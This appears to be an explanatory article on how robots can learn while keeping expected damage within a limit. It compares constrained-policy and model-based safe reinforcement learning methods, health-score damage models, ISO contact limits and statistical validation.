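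According to Willow Garage, the PR2's own controller allows up to 30 N·m in the five joints from the shoulder to the forearm and 10 N·m in the two wrist joints. The comparison arm could therefore probably use about ten times as much torque in its larger joints, though its policy may not have commanded that much. A fixed limit of 2 N·m might have prevented just as many spills, but Held and colleagues did not report testing one. The almond results therefore support using low torque more clearly than they support the rule for adjusting it.

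A slow or nearly stationary arm will usually spill less. Without a score for the swirling (the return), nobody can tell how much performance the robot gave up to spill about ten fewer almonds per run.

Held and colleagues do not report the proxy, p_u · T_lim, for the almond test, so the results can't show how many almonds correspond to one unit of it, or whether spillage increases in proportion to it. The owner of the cup therefore would not know how many almonds to expect on the floor if the proxy were limited to 1.3.

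The tests showed that the method can work for one task on one robot. A real arm learned for several minutes under a changing torque limit, its calculated damage stayed within bounds, and it spilled less than an unrestricted arm. The tests cannot show how often the method would fail, or whether it would work where damage comes from something other than a tilted hand.

The PR2 also suits this approach unusually well. According to Willow Garage, springs support the weight of its arms, so the motors can be small, and an arm stops when it hits something because contact pushes the motors back. Traditional industrial robots lack this protection. An arm without such springs needs torque just to hold itself up, so starting it at 0.1 N·m could make it sag and tip the cup before it had learned anything.

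## Which other methods keep to the limit while the robot is still learning?

Other methods restrict the choice of policy instead of weakening the motors. They estimate the expected damage of a new policy before the robot runs it, and reject the policy if the estimate is too high. Some base the estimate on the previous policy's runs, and others on a learned model of how the robot moves.

### Small updates from recent runs

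Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. Unlike the torque method, CPO does not assume that damage depends on something an engineer can turn down, such as torque. This is probably the assumption they found restrictive, though they did not say which one they meant. CPO works with any cost that the robot can record at each step, and with any neural network policy.

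The calculation relies on the *cost advantage* of an action, A_C. Suppose the arm takes that action once and then follows its present policy for the rest of the run. A_C is the resulting change in expected discounted cost, compared with following the present policy throughout. If J_C(π_k) is the expected discounted cost of the present policy, the estimate for a new policy is:

estimated cost = J_C(π_k) + (average A_C) / (1 − γ)

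The average covers the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new policy would take there. The algorithm can find this average without running the new policy, by reweighting the recorded actions. If the new policy would choose a recorded action 1.2 times as often as the old one did, that action gets a weight of 1.2.

The reward advantage, A_R, is the same quantity for reward. Each update then solves a small constrained problem:

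maximise the average A_R

subject to estimated cost ≤ D_safe

and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ

With γ = 0.95, a discounted limit of 10 corresponds to steady damage of 0.5 per step. If the current policy's expected discounted damage is 9, the new policy's may be at most 1 higher. Since 1/(1 − γ) is 20, the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage of up to 1/20 = 0.05.

Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the KL divergence as quadratic. It then checks the proposed policy against the recorded data and shortens the step until the estimates meet the limits. CPO calculates a new multiplier for every update, whereas ordinary multiplier methods carry over the old one and adjust it gradually.

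### How wrong the estimate can be

Like the torque method's predictions, the estimate ignores the change in the states that the robot visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that this can push the new policy's expected cost above the limit by at most:

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average over all states. A single state can make ε large, even if the arm almost never reaches it. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over the whole run, and the other comes from small changes in action leading to increasingly different states over time.

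For δ = 0.01, √(2δ) is about 0.141. The table compares the bound with the highest possible discounted cost if damage can't exceed 3 per step.

| γ | Worst-case excess | Limit (0.5 per step) | Highest possible cost | Bound is uninformative if ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 54ε | 10 | 60 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 1,400ε | 50 | 300 | 0.18 |

With γ = 0.99, the bound is worthless if the new policy adds 0.2 to expected future cost in even one state. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows expected cost to exceed a limit of 10 by 5.4.

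The stricter update, which provably stays within the limit, adds the worst-case error to the estimated cost before comparing the total with the limit. In the example with room for 1 more unit of cost and ε at 0.1, it would restrict the KL divergence to about 0.00035 instead of 0.01, even if the estimated cost did not change. Achiam and colleagues therefore expected its steps to be too small.

A bound this loose can still guide a useful update. It shows that the algorithm has to control the average KL divergence over states the robot has already visited, which can be measured from the recorded data. The error also shrinks faster than the step does. Halving the change in every action probability halves both √(2δ) and ε, so the worst-case error falls to a quarter while the expected gain in return falls only by about half. The estimate is therefore reliable for small enough updates, although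 the bound is a poor guide to how small they must be. The algorithm also measures the cost again after each update, so it can correct an excess at the next one. The proof treats the averages as exact, so this argument does not cover sampling error.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO only in simulation. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, for the circle task only, a simple humanoid. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. A multiplier method usually finished within the limit but often exceeded it during training. With the ant, the multiplier method kept the cost roughly acceptable only until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Starting with a very large multiplier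 prevented overshooting for the point mass, but could substantially reduce its return.

A method that keeps close to the limit can still exceed it. The published curves average over five or ten random seeds, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even where the average did not, and a policy exactly on the limit has no margin for error. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a margin in most of their tests by counting the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state as damage, in addition to the damage for being in one. This almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. The prediction came from a learned model, and later methods rely on such models much more heavily.

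### Safe under every plausible model

A model of the robot predicts the next state from the present state and action. With a reliable model, the learner could calculate the expected damage of any policy without running it. After a few runs, however, many models fit the data, so a cautious learner accepts only policies that meet the limit under all of them.

Suppose the friction in the arm's joints could be low, medium or high, and three swirls have the following expected damage per step:

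| Swirl | Low friction | Medium friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fast | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With a limit of 0.5, only the slow swirl is acceptable at first. If runs of the slow swirl rule out low friction, the worst case for the moderate swirl falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and the arm may use it. If later runs rule out medium friction too, the fast swirl becomes acceptable at 0.45. The arm never has to try a swirl to find out whether it is safe. But if the real friction is lower than every value on the list, even the slow swirl may exceed the limit.

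Real robots have infinitely many plausible models. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that gives a prediction for every state and action together with a margin of uncertainty, which is wide where data are scarce. The plausible models are those that stay within the margin everywhere, and the requirement becomes:

max over plausible models f of E[C | π, f] ≤ D_safe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm on this requirement. It begins with a set of policies known to be safe. A new policy joins the set if it is similar to a member whose worst-case damage is far enough below the limit to allow for the difference between them. For a fixed number of episodes, the robot ignores its task and runs whichever safe policy should be most informative. It then starts to maximise reward.

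The method includes an exploration phase because a robot that pursues only reward may never collect the data that would show a better policy to be safe. For example, the arm might have to wiggle a joint to find out the joint's friction, which earns no reward. As and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe with high probability and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. However, the method requires a maximum over plausible models, which a computer generally can't calculate. Practical versions approximate this maximum, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

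### A finite sample of models

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require expected cost to stay within the limit in every episode, where the cost C is the undiscounted total over the episode's T steps. They replace the infinite set of models with a random sample and prove their guarantee for the sample.

Before learning starts, the algorithm draws M models from the Gaussian process. Suppose each has a probability q of being close to the real robot, meaning that its predictions are within a small distance ζ of the truth everywhere. The probability that none of the models is close is (1 − q)^M, and the user picks M large enough to bring this below a chosen failure probability, p_fail. If q is 1 per cent and p_fail is 5 per cent, 299 models are enough. More complex robots require many more models. Doubling the number of coordinates in the state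 squares q, here to 0.01 per cent, which raises the number of models needed to about 30,000.

Nobody knows which model is the close one, so a policy has to meet the limit under all of them. The close model is also slightly wrong, so the limit has to be stricter by a margin Δ:

E[C | π, model m] ≤ D_safe − Δ for m = 1, …, M

Δ = ζ √k T² C_max / σ

In this formula, k is the number of state coordinates, C_max is the highest possible damage per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the robot's motion. Vignola and colleagues show that a policy's expected damage on the real robot differs from its expected damage under the close model by at most Δ. A policy that meets the stricter limit under the close model therefore meets the original limit on the real robot.

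After each run, the algorithm narrows the margin of uncertainty and clips every sampled model to fit inside it. If the real robot's behaviour lies within the margin, clipping can only bring a model closer to that behaviour. The models' predictions gradually converge and the worst case among them improves, so more policies meet the damage limit even in that worst case.

The algorithm picks the policy with the highest predicted return among the safe policies that visit enough uncertain states. Often the requirement to visit uncertain states doesn't change the choice, because the safe policy with the highest predicted return already meets it. When no safe policy meets it, there is little left to learn, so the algorithm stops exploring and outputs the best safe policy it can find.

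Keeping Δ small can require an extremely accurate model. Suppose the arm with the cup is described only by its seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, and each run has 200 steps, damage of up to 3 per step and a damage limit of 100. To keep Δ down to 10, one of the sampled models would have to match the real arm to within about a 45,000th of the noise. Vignola and colleagues accept that their formula for M is a conservative worst case, and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

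### Assumptions and guarantee

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. It also assumes that the robot differs from a prior model, such as a simulator, by a smooth correction whose size and complexity have a known bound, B. At least one policy must stay within the limit, with room to spare, under every model that B allows. The margin Δ must be smaller than that room, so that the policy still meets the limit when it becomes stricter.

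If I were insuring the robot, I would question assumption B first, but inspecting a robot can't show whether B is true.

If B is too small, the real robot may lie outside the plausible set, in which case the guarantee fails. If B is too large, no policy passes and the robot can't start.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2p_fail, every policy that the robot runs has expected cost within the limit. The bound counts p_fail twice, once for the chance that the sample contains no close model and once for the chance that the Gaussian process excludes the truth. With p_fail at 2.5 per cent, every policy would stay within the limit in at least 95 per cent of learning processes. More than 5 per cent of individual runs could still cause damage, because the limit applies to average cost.

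Vignola and colleagues also prove that learning ends after a finite number of episodes, with a return close to the best achievable. In their bound, halving the permitted shortfall in return requires at least four times as many episodes. "Achievable" covers only policies that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. This excludes some good policies, such as a fast swirl that the robot could reach only by passing through a range of unsafe speeds.

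### Tests on a pendulum, a cart and a car

Vignola and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds for each task. It stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best return. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks, which is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps the algorithm stay within it. On the pendulum, the algorithm also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

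These tests follow the theory only loosely. The team used 30 models, which would be enough for a p_fail of 5 per cent only if each had about a 9.5 per cent chance of being close. In the main tests they drew a fresh prediction at each step instead of keeping 30 consistent models, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. They also enforced the limits with a fixed penalty on any excess. In a separate comparison, the sampling method covered by the proof produced no violations either, so the shortcut is probably not why the main tests had none.

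The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Damage was measured as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. The computing time of Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of data points, so the team instead used an *ensemble*, meaning five neural networks that learn the same task separately and whose predictions differ where data are scarce. They state that the theorems do not apply to this version.

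Before the car began to learn, the team collected 25,000 steps of real driving, about seven minutes, with a safe but not very good policy. Over the next 75 episodes, the car improved on that policy and stayed within the limit on average across three seeds. A version that relied on the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often the method would fail. However, the car is a harder test than a pendulum because its control signals and position measurements arrive late.

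### Handing over in the middle of a run

A robot can also try an ambitious policy and switch to a safe one before it uses up its damage allowance. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this by checking each action before the robot takes it:

cost so far + γ^t × pessimistic future cost < D_safe

The pessimistic estimate of future damage assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. It includes an extra amount for states where the model is uncertain, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model. If the total reaches the limit, the robot switches to the safe policy.

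Suppose the limit is 10, γ is 0.95, and the arm has accumulated discounted damage of 6 after 20 steps, when γ^t is about 0.36. If the pessimistic estimate of an action's future damage is 9, the total is 6 + 0.36 × 9 ≈ 9.2, so the arm may take the action. If the estimate is 12, the total is about 10.3, so the arm switches to the safe policy.

Learning takes place in the model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the return the safe policy would have earned from that point. This rewards the learner for avoiding the switch whenever it can safely earn a higher return by itself. The constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one, which standard algorithms can solve without a multiplier.

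Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the limit on expected cost with probability at least 1 − p_fail, under assumptions about noise and smoothness similar to those above. They also prove that the total return the robot loses during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. ActSafe's guarantee on return covers only the final policy, so the robot may perform badly while it explores.

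In simulated tests on five tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout training. On the same type of race car, it roughly doubled the return of a starting policy from a simulator and kept average cost within the limit across five seeds. Vignola and colleagues later compared the two methods in simulation, with 25 runs per task, and reported that their own earned higher rewards and also stayed within the limit. They tested the ensemble version of their method, so the results support the practical algorithm more than the theory.

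### A stock of policies from simulation

An earlier method, *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), learns all its policies in simulation rather than on the real robot. It builds a large stock of policies, each the safest it can find for a particular outcome, such as sliding a hockey puck to a given spot. It scores each policy by its worst result under a range of frictions or other conditions. The real robot then tries policies from the stock and uses the results to correct the simulated predictions of reward and safety.

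The robot may try a policy only if the policy's predicted safety score is still acceptable after subtracting κ standard deviations. If the predictions and their uncertainties are correct, κ = 2 limits the chance of a violation to 2.3 per cent per trial. Over 20 independent trials, the chance of at least one violation could reach 37 per cent.

Kaushik and colleagues recorded no violations in eight repeats of 15 trials on a real Kuka arm that had to keep the puck away from the table's edge. Without the learned correction for safety, the arm averaged 4.4 violations per repeat, even though the policies were the safest available in simulation. But the robot can only choose from its stock of policies, which may not contain a very good one for its task.

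### The safe starting policy

All these methods need a safe starting point. CPO's stricter update always has a solution if the first policy is feasible. ActSafe requires at least one safe policy. Wendl and colleagues' method requires a safe policy that can take over, and Vignola and colleagues' method requires a policy that passes under every plausible model. SafeAPT needs at least one policy in its stock with an acceptable cautious prediction.

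Better mathematics can't remove this requirement, because the robot has no data before it first moves. Any first policy could do more damage than the limit allows with some robot in some room, and only prior knowledge can rule those cases out. The torque method also needs prior knowledge, but of how damage rises with torque rather than of a particular policy.

The starting policy can come from a simulator, from recorded data or from a person who writes a cautious controller. Testing a policy in a simulator shows that it is safe only if we know how far the simulation may differ from reality, which is often what the robot was supposed to learn. Recorded data must first be collected, and the race car's seven minutes of driving came from a policy that was already safe, so someone had solved the safety problem, though not the racing problem, before learning began. These methods therefore help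 much more with improving a robot that already behaves acceptably than with teaching one that has never held a cup.

### Guarantees and their price

The table sets out what each method's theory promises if its assumptions hold.

| Method | Promise about damage | Probability | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small updates (CPO) | Expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than the worst-case formula | Certain, if the estimates are exact | Fresh runs for every update, and possible excesses |
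| Stock of simulated policies (SafeAPT) | The safety score of each trial is acceptable | 97.7% per trial for κ = 2 | No policies outside the stock |
| Worst plausible model (ActSafe) | Every policy is within the limit | High, at a level the user sets | Early episodes without regard to reward |
| Safe policy takes over (Wendl and colleagues' method) | Every episode is within the limit on average | At least 1 − p_fail | Lower return whenever the safe policy takes over |
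| Sampled models (Vignola and colleagues' method) | Every policy is within the limit | At least 1 − 2p_fail | A stricter limit, and many models to check |

The probabilities are not directly comparable. SafeAPT's probability applies to each trial separately, so the risk accumulates over trials, while the two 2026 methods each give a single probability for the whole of learning. CPO's guarantee is not probabilistic, but it allows the limit to be exceeded by an amount that can be larger than the limit itself.

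The 2026 methods offer the most to an owner with a simulator or a cautious controller, because they allow for what the robot has not yet learned and have worked on a real car. But the proofs require a well-calibrated model, and the versions that ran on the car used neural network ensembles, which may not be well calibrated. An owner who needs the guarantee itself, perhaps for an insurer, would have to use a Gaussian process, a simpler robot and far more sampled models than any of these tests used.

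## How is damage measured, and how is the limit chosen and checked?

Limiting expected damage requires a number for the damage, d, from each step or at least each run. A robot rarely has this number, because its sensors measure joint angles, motor currents and perhaps the force at the wrist, but not how badly a glass has cracked or what the glass was worth. Held and colleagues used the unsafety rate multiplied by the torque limit as a substitute. Other methods use different substitutes, and a limit protects only against the harm that its substitute detects.

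### Substitutes for a damage reading

A count of unsafe steps is the easiest substitute for measuring damage directly, because the robot can often work it out from its own joint angles. But every unsafe step counts the same. At 20 steps per second, a robot hand that tilts a cup too far for one second adds 20 to the count, whether the cup is full or empty.

Damage can be measured by contact force, which is close to the physical cause of breakage. The cost of a step could be the amount by which the force exceeds a threshold, so that a hard knock has a higher cost than a light one. However, a single threshold can't suit every object in a kitchen, since a force that breaks a wineglass may leave a saucepan unmarked. Force is also a poor measure of the damage from spilling water on a laptop or leaving a plastic toy near a flame.

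A model of harm to objects can give each object its own threshold and can also cover damage from heat and liquids. It needs much more information, including which object the robot touched and how fragile that object is. A simulator has most of it, but a real robot has to infer it from camera images.

| Substitute | What it requires | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count of unsafe steps | A safety condition and the robot's own state | Severity, and accidents while the condition holds |
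| Force above a threshold | Force sensors or estimates | Differences in fragility, heat, liquids |
| Modelled harm to objects | Forces, temperatures and parameters for each object | Anything that the model or its parameters get wrong |

### Health scores from 100 to 0

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026) models harm to objects in simulated household tasks. It gives the robot and every tracked object a health score from 100 (undamaged) to 0 (completely damaged). Each rigid part of an object has its own score, and the object's score is the lowest of these, so a laptop with a completely damaged screen scores 0 even if its keyboard is undamaged.

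Mechanical damage depends on contact forces. The software splits each force on a part into a component along the direction in which the part accelerates and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of the first components to get F∥, which mostly reflects knocks and drops, and those of the second to get F⊥, which mostly reflects squeezing and steady pushing. Because it adds sizes, two fingers that squeeze an egg with 20 newtons (N) each produce a total of 40 N, even though their forces cancel. The damage in one simulation step is then:

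load = a·F∥ + b·F⊥

d_mech = K · max(load − load_min, 0)

The weights a and b set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. The object takes no damage below the threshold load_min, and loses K points of health for each newton above it. The next table applies the formula to some of the published parameters, for a 55 N knock that lasts one step and acts entirely along the direction of acceleration.

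| Object | a | b | load_min | K | Health after the knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 100 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 | 100 |

Thermal damage grows with each degree outside the temperature range that an object tolerates. The robot loses 1 point per step for every degree above 40, and a laptop loses 0.1 points per step for every degree above 50. Fluid damage depends on how many simulated liquid particles touch the object. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each additional one, so 40 particles ruin it in a single step. Balaji and colleagues used two simulators, of which OmniGibson represents heat and liquids, while RoboCasa supports only mechanical damage.

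The choice of substitute can change which of two behaviours looks safer. Suppose one robot shelves a box by pushing a bag of flour aside with 20 N for 40 steps, and another taps a wineglass once with 20 N. A count of contact steps makes the first robot 40 times worse, and so does the total force above a threshold of 10 N. The health scores make the second robot worse, because the flour loses nothing and the glass is destroyed.

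In an appendix, Balaji and colleagues show how to use the scores in a constrained Markov decision process. The cost of each step is the damage from all three sources, and the expected discounted total must stay within a budget, which corresponds to D_safe. The formula limits an average, so single runs can exceed the budget, although they describe it as the most health that the robot or any object may lose in a run. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine the losses of several objects. Health is part of the state, so the state reflects the damage an object has already taken.

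### Tests with the health scores

The software comes with 32 household tasks, most of which have a shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage. Balaji and colleagues used eight tasks to test GR00T, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They gave it no extra training for these tasks. In the table, "harmless" means that the model completed the task without recorded damage.

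| Simulated task | Completed | Completed and harmless | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Pick up scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% | 22 |

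GR00T opened the microwave door in 92 per cent of trials, but in only 4 per cent without damage. Across the eight tasks, it completed an average of 60 per cent of trials, and 11 per cent without damage. Average health was 34, so the damage was probably worse than trivial scratches, if the parameters are reasonable. The 4 per cent figure alone can't show this, because any loss of health stops a run from counting as harmless.

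The row for moving an item to the microwave shows a weakness of the harmless completion rate. Every completed run was harmless, yet average health was only 29, so the failed runs must have done the damage. Expected damage counts failed runs too, so it is the better measure for an owner who has to replace whatever the robot breaks.

Balaji and colleagues state that they ran 30 episodes per task, but every percentage in these results is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 episodes. They also give the stove's average health as 0.2192. If 8 per cent of runs were harmless, the average on a 100-point scale must be at least 8, so 0.2192 is probably a fraction of 1. The table converts it to 22.

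The researchers also used the scores to choose training data. Human operators steered the simulated robot through five tasks, half the time with health bars on the screen and half the time without. The researchers then trained policies to imitate different subsets of these demonstrations. On the task of wiping a countertop, a policy trained on all the demonstrations finished every run, but kept every object's health above 95 in only 35 per cent of them. Discarding the demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95 substantially raised the share of safe completions across the tasks.

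Two policies then ran on a real Franka Panda arm, which had to shelve a cereal box among fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. Each policy got ten trials per task. The real objects had no health scores, so people judged by eye whether anything toppled or got wet.

| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without health bars | 70% | 5% | 75% |
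| All demonstrations, minus the damaging ones | 75% | 65% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 trials in 20 to 3 in 20. If the two policies were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 3,000 experiments, so the improvement is very probably real. But filtering may not explain all of it, because the safer policy learned partly from operators who had seen the health bars and the other policy did not. The test also shows only that the scores can separate careful demonstrations from careless ones, which is easier than measuring damage accurately.

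For reinforcement learning, Balaji and colleagues subtracted a weighted penalty for damage from the reward. With only the task reward, a policy trained from scratch to put down a plate learned to drop it, because that was the quickest way to reduce the distance to the target. With the penalty, over 80 per cent of runs were safe, compared with almost none without it. Fine-tuning an existing policy raised safe completions from 20 to 100 per cent for moving a cup of water, and a different method raised them from 13 to 33 per cent for the cereal box. But a penalty still lets a policy accept more damage in return for enough reward, and none of these runs enforced the budget from the appendix, so the results don't show whether an algorithm can keep expected damage below a chosen number of health points.

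### How far the scores can be trusted

People set the parameters by hand for each object. Balaji and colleagues say that this takes little expertise, because users can start from a similar object and adjust the values until the behaviour looks right. They hope that language models will take over much of this work. Not all the published values are plausible. The beer bottle has the same parameters as the wineglass, so a knock of 16 N, roughly the weight of 1.6 kilograms, destroys either in one step, which is believable only for the glass.

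The software also subtracts damage at every simulation step, and the formula has no term for how long a step lasts. Halving the step length therefore makes the same steady push do about twice as much damage. As a result, a budget of 5 points may be much stricter or looser in one simulator than in another.

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate cracking, burning and spilling. They argue that the approximations are good enough, but they did not break real plates to check whether 50 points of lost health corresponds to a chip or a crack. This may not matter much for ranking policies, but an owner who sets a limit of 5 points of damage per run needs to know how much physical damage that allows.

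### Choosing D_safe

The limit has to be in the same units as the damage. If a wineglass and a laptop each have 100 health points, a limit of 5 points of expected damage per run permits either a 5-point scratch in every run or the destruction of one object in one run out of 20. Adding up the points lost also treats destroying the wineglass as being as bad as destroying the laptop.

Converting the scores to money fixes part of this. Ruining a 5-euro glass then counts as 5 euros of damage, and ruining a 1,000-euro laptop counts as 1,000. An owner who runs the robot 2,000 times a year and can afford 2,000 euros of repairs a year would set D_safe to 1 euro per run. This works less well for partial damage, because a laptop at 80 per cent health would not sell for 800 euros.

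Harm to people is much harder to include. The health scores cover only objects and the robot. Adding harm to people to the same total would require pricing injuries in euros, and it would let the robot trade one kind of harm for the other. With a limit of 10 per run, a robot that cut its damage to crockery from 9 to 4 could cause five more units of harm to people and still stay within the limit. Separate limits for the two kinds of harm prevent this trade and remove the need to price injuries, although somebody still has to decide how much of each harm to allow.

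Held and colleagues define D_safe as how much expected damage "we are willing to tolerate", but do not say who "we" are. For a wineglass, the obvious answer is its owner. A guest who gets hit by the arm did not choose the limit and gains little from the robot's faster learning. Arguably, owners should set the limit for their own property, and the people at risk should have a say in any limit on injury.

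### What robot safety standards offer

Industrial safety standards already set limits on physical contact between robots and people, and many groups had a chance to influence them. The second part of ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers complete robot installations. The 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), lists manufacturers, regulators, employers and trade unions among the groups invited to take part in drafting.

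The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO, 2016), which was written for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO confirmed it in 2022 and still lists it as published, but marked it for revision in June 2025. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes most of its requirements. The contact limits moved into an annex of that edition unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

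The annex is non-binding guidance. However, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the main text refers to it and now requires companies that install collaborative robots to measure contact forces and pressures. In the European Union, the whole standard is a voluntary way to meet the legal requirements for machinery, according to the Slovak standards office's edition (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2025).

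The annex sets a maximum force and pressure for each of 29 regions of the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) says the criterion is that an unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and that even slight injuries are unacceptable. For a brief impact from which the body can recoil, the limits are at least twice those for clamping.

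A robot needs a speed limit that it can apply before the collision happens. Zanella and colleagues derive one by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for soft tissue. The tissue feels the greatest force when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment both masses move at the same speed. Setting the energy stored in the spring equal to the most that the tissue can take without pain gives:

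v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The standard uses 2 kilograms for a forearm. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 4 kilograms, k is 40,000 newtons per metre and F_max is 300 newtons. Then μ is 1.33 kilograms and the robot may move at up to 1.3 metres per second. If a table stops the forearm from recoiling, the forearm behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so μ rises to 4 kilograms. With a clamping limit of 150 newtons, the speed limit drops to about 0.38 metres per second.

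Behrens and colleagues report that most limits in the 2016 document are preliminary because they rest on unverified figures from earlier literature. They tested 112 volunteers by pressing or striking 28 places on the body with gradually increasing force until the volunteer felt slight pain. Pain thresholds differed between men and women in some parts of the body, so contact within a limit that suits an average worker may hurt many others. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers felt pain at values below the limits in the 2016 document, which suggests that some of those limits are too high to prevent pain. However, the highest values they could bear were above the limits and caused minor bruising in only a few volunteers.

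The shape of the robot also matters. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that the threshold for an impact on the shoulder muscle was about 272 N for a cylinder but 168 N for a wedge. The survey found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered hands.

Even good contact limits don't provide a value for D_safe, because they specify how hard a contact may be, whereas D_safe specifies how much damage is acceptable on average. In the terms of the original method, contact limits supply the safety condition and its threshold, u_lim. One could count the contacts above the threshold and limit their expected number, but the standard allows none, and a learned policy with random actions can rarely guarantee that. This is presumably why, as the survey of robotic hands reports, practical installations put fixed limits on speed and force around the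 learned policy, along with zones that the robot may not enter. It seems sensible to use fixed limits to protect people and a limit on expected damage to protect objects such as crockery.

The standards do not cover damage to crockery. ISO 10218-2 also excludes household robots, service robots that the public can access, and the hazards of carrying an arm around on a mobile platform. It therefore does not cover the robots for which Balaji and colleagues designed their tasks.

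Learning also makes validation harder, even in a factory. ISO treats the whole application as the thing to validate, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program, because an arm that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a knife. Each time a robot updates its policy, it changes part of that application, so earlier measurements remain valid only if a separate controller still enforces the same limits on speed and force.

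### The rule of three

Once somebody has chosen a limit, somebody else has to check that the robot meets it. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly at the limit in Held and colleagues' example, one major accident per billion miles. If accidents are independent and equally likely on every mile, the probability that it drives m miles without one is:

P(no accident) = e^(−m / 1,000,000,000)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car averages fewer than one major accident per billion miles, the test must be long enough that a car at that limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without one. This gives a test distance of m = −ln(0.05) × 1 billion, or about 3 billion miles. A thousand test cars that each covered 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years.

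By the *rule of three*, after n independent trials without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 3/n. For trials that either cause damage or don't, the exact calculation solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the probability of damage per trial. The next table applies it to ten-second runs like those of the cup task.

| Limit on damaging runs | Clean runs needed | Time in motion |
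|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 hours |

A robot arm can pass the less demanding of these tests in an afternoon, but few experiments are that long. Held and colleagues used batches of five runs between updates, and five runs without damage can't rule out a damage rate of 45 per cent. The safer policy on the real Franka arm was unsafe in 3 of 20 trials, so its true rate of unsafe trials could still be 34 per cent.

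If the car has one major accident during the test, it needs about 4.7 billion miles in total to support the same conclusion. A car that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. A car with half the permitted accident rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 3 billion miles without a major accident, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74 per cent chance. In practice, a car has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass.

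These figures assume that the policy stays the same. Each update changes a learning robot's policy, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again each time. Earlier miles still provide some evidence if the change was small, but using them requires a bound on how much the update could have changed the damage, and such bounds are usually loose. The test conditions must also match those of real use, because three billion miles on dry motorways would provide little evidence about driving on icy streets.

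The rule of three limits only how often damage happens, so bounding expected damage again requires multiplying by the worst possible damage. After 300 runs without damage, the damage rate is likely at most 1 run in 100, so if no run can do more than 500 euros of damage, expected damage is likely at most 5 euros per run. If there is no known maximum, no number of runs without damage can bound expected damage.

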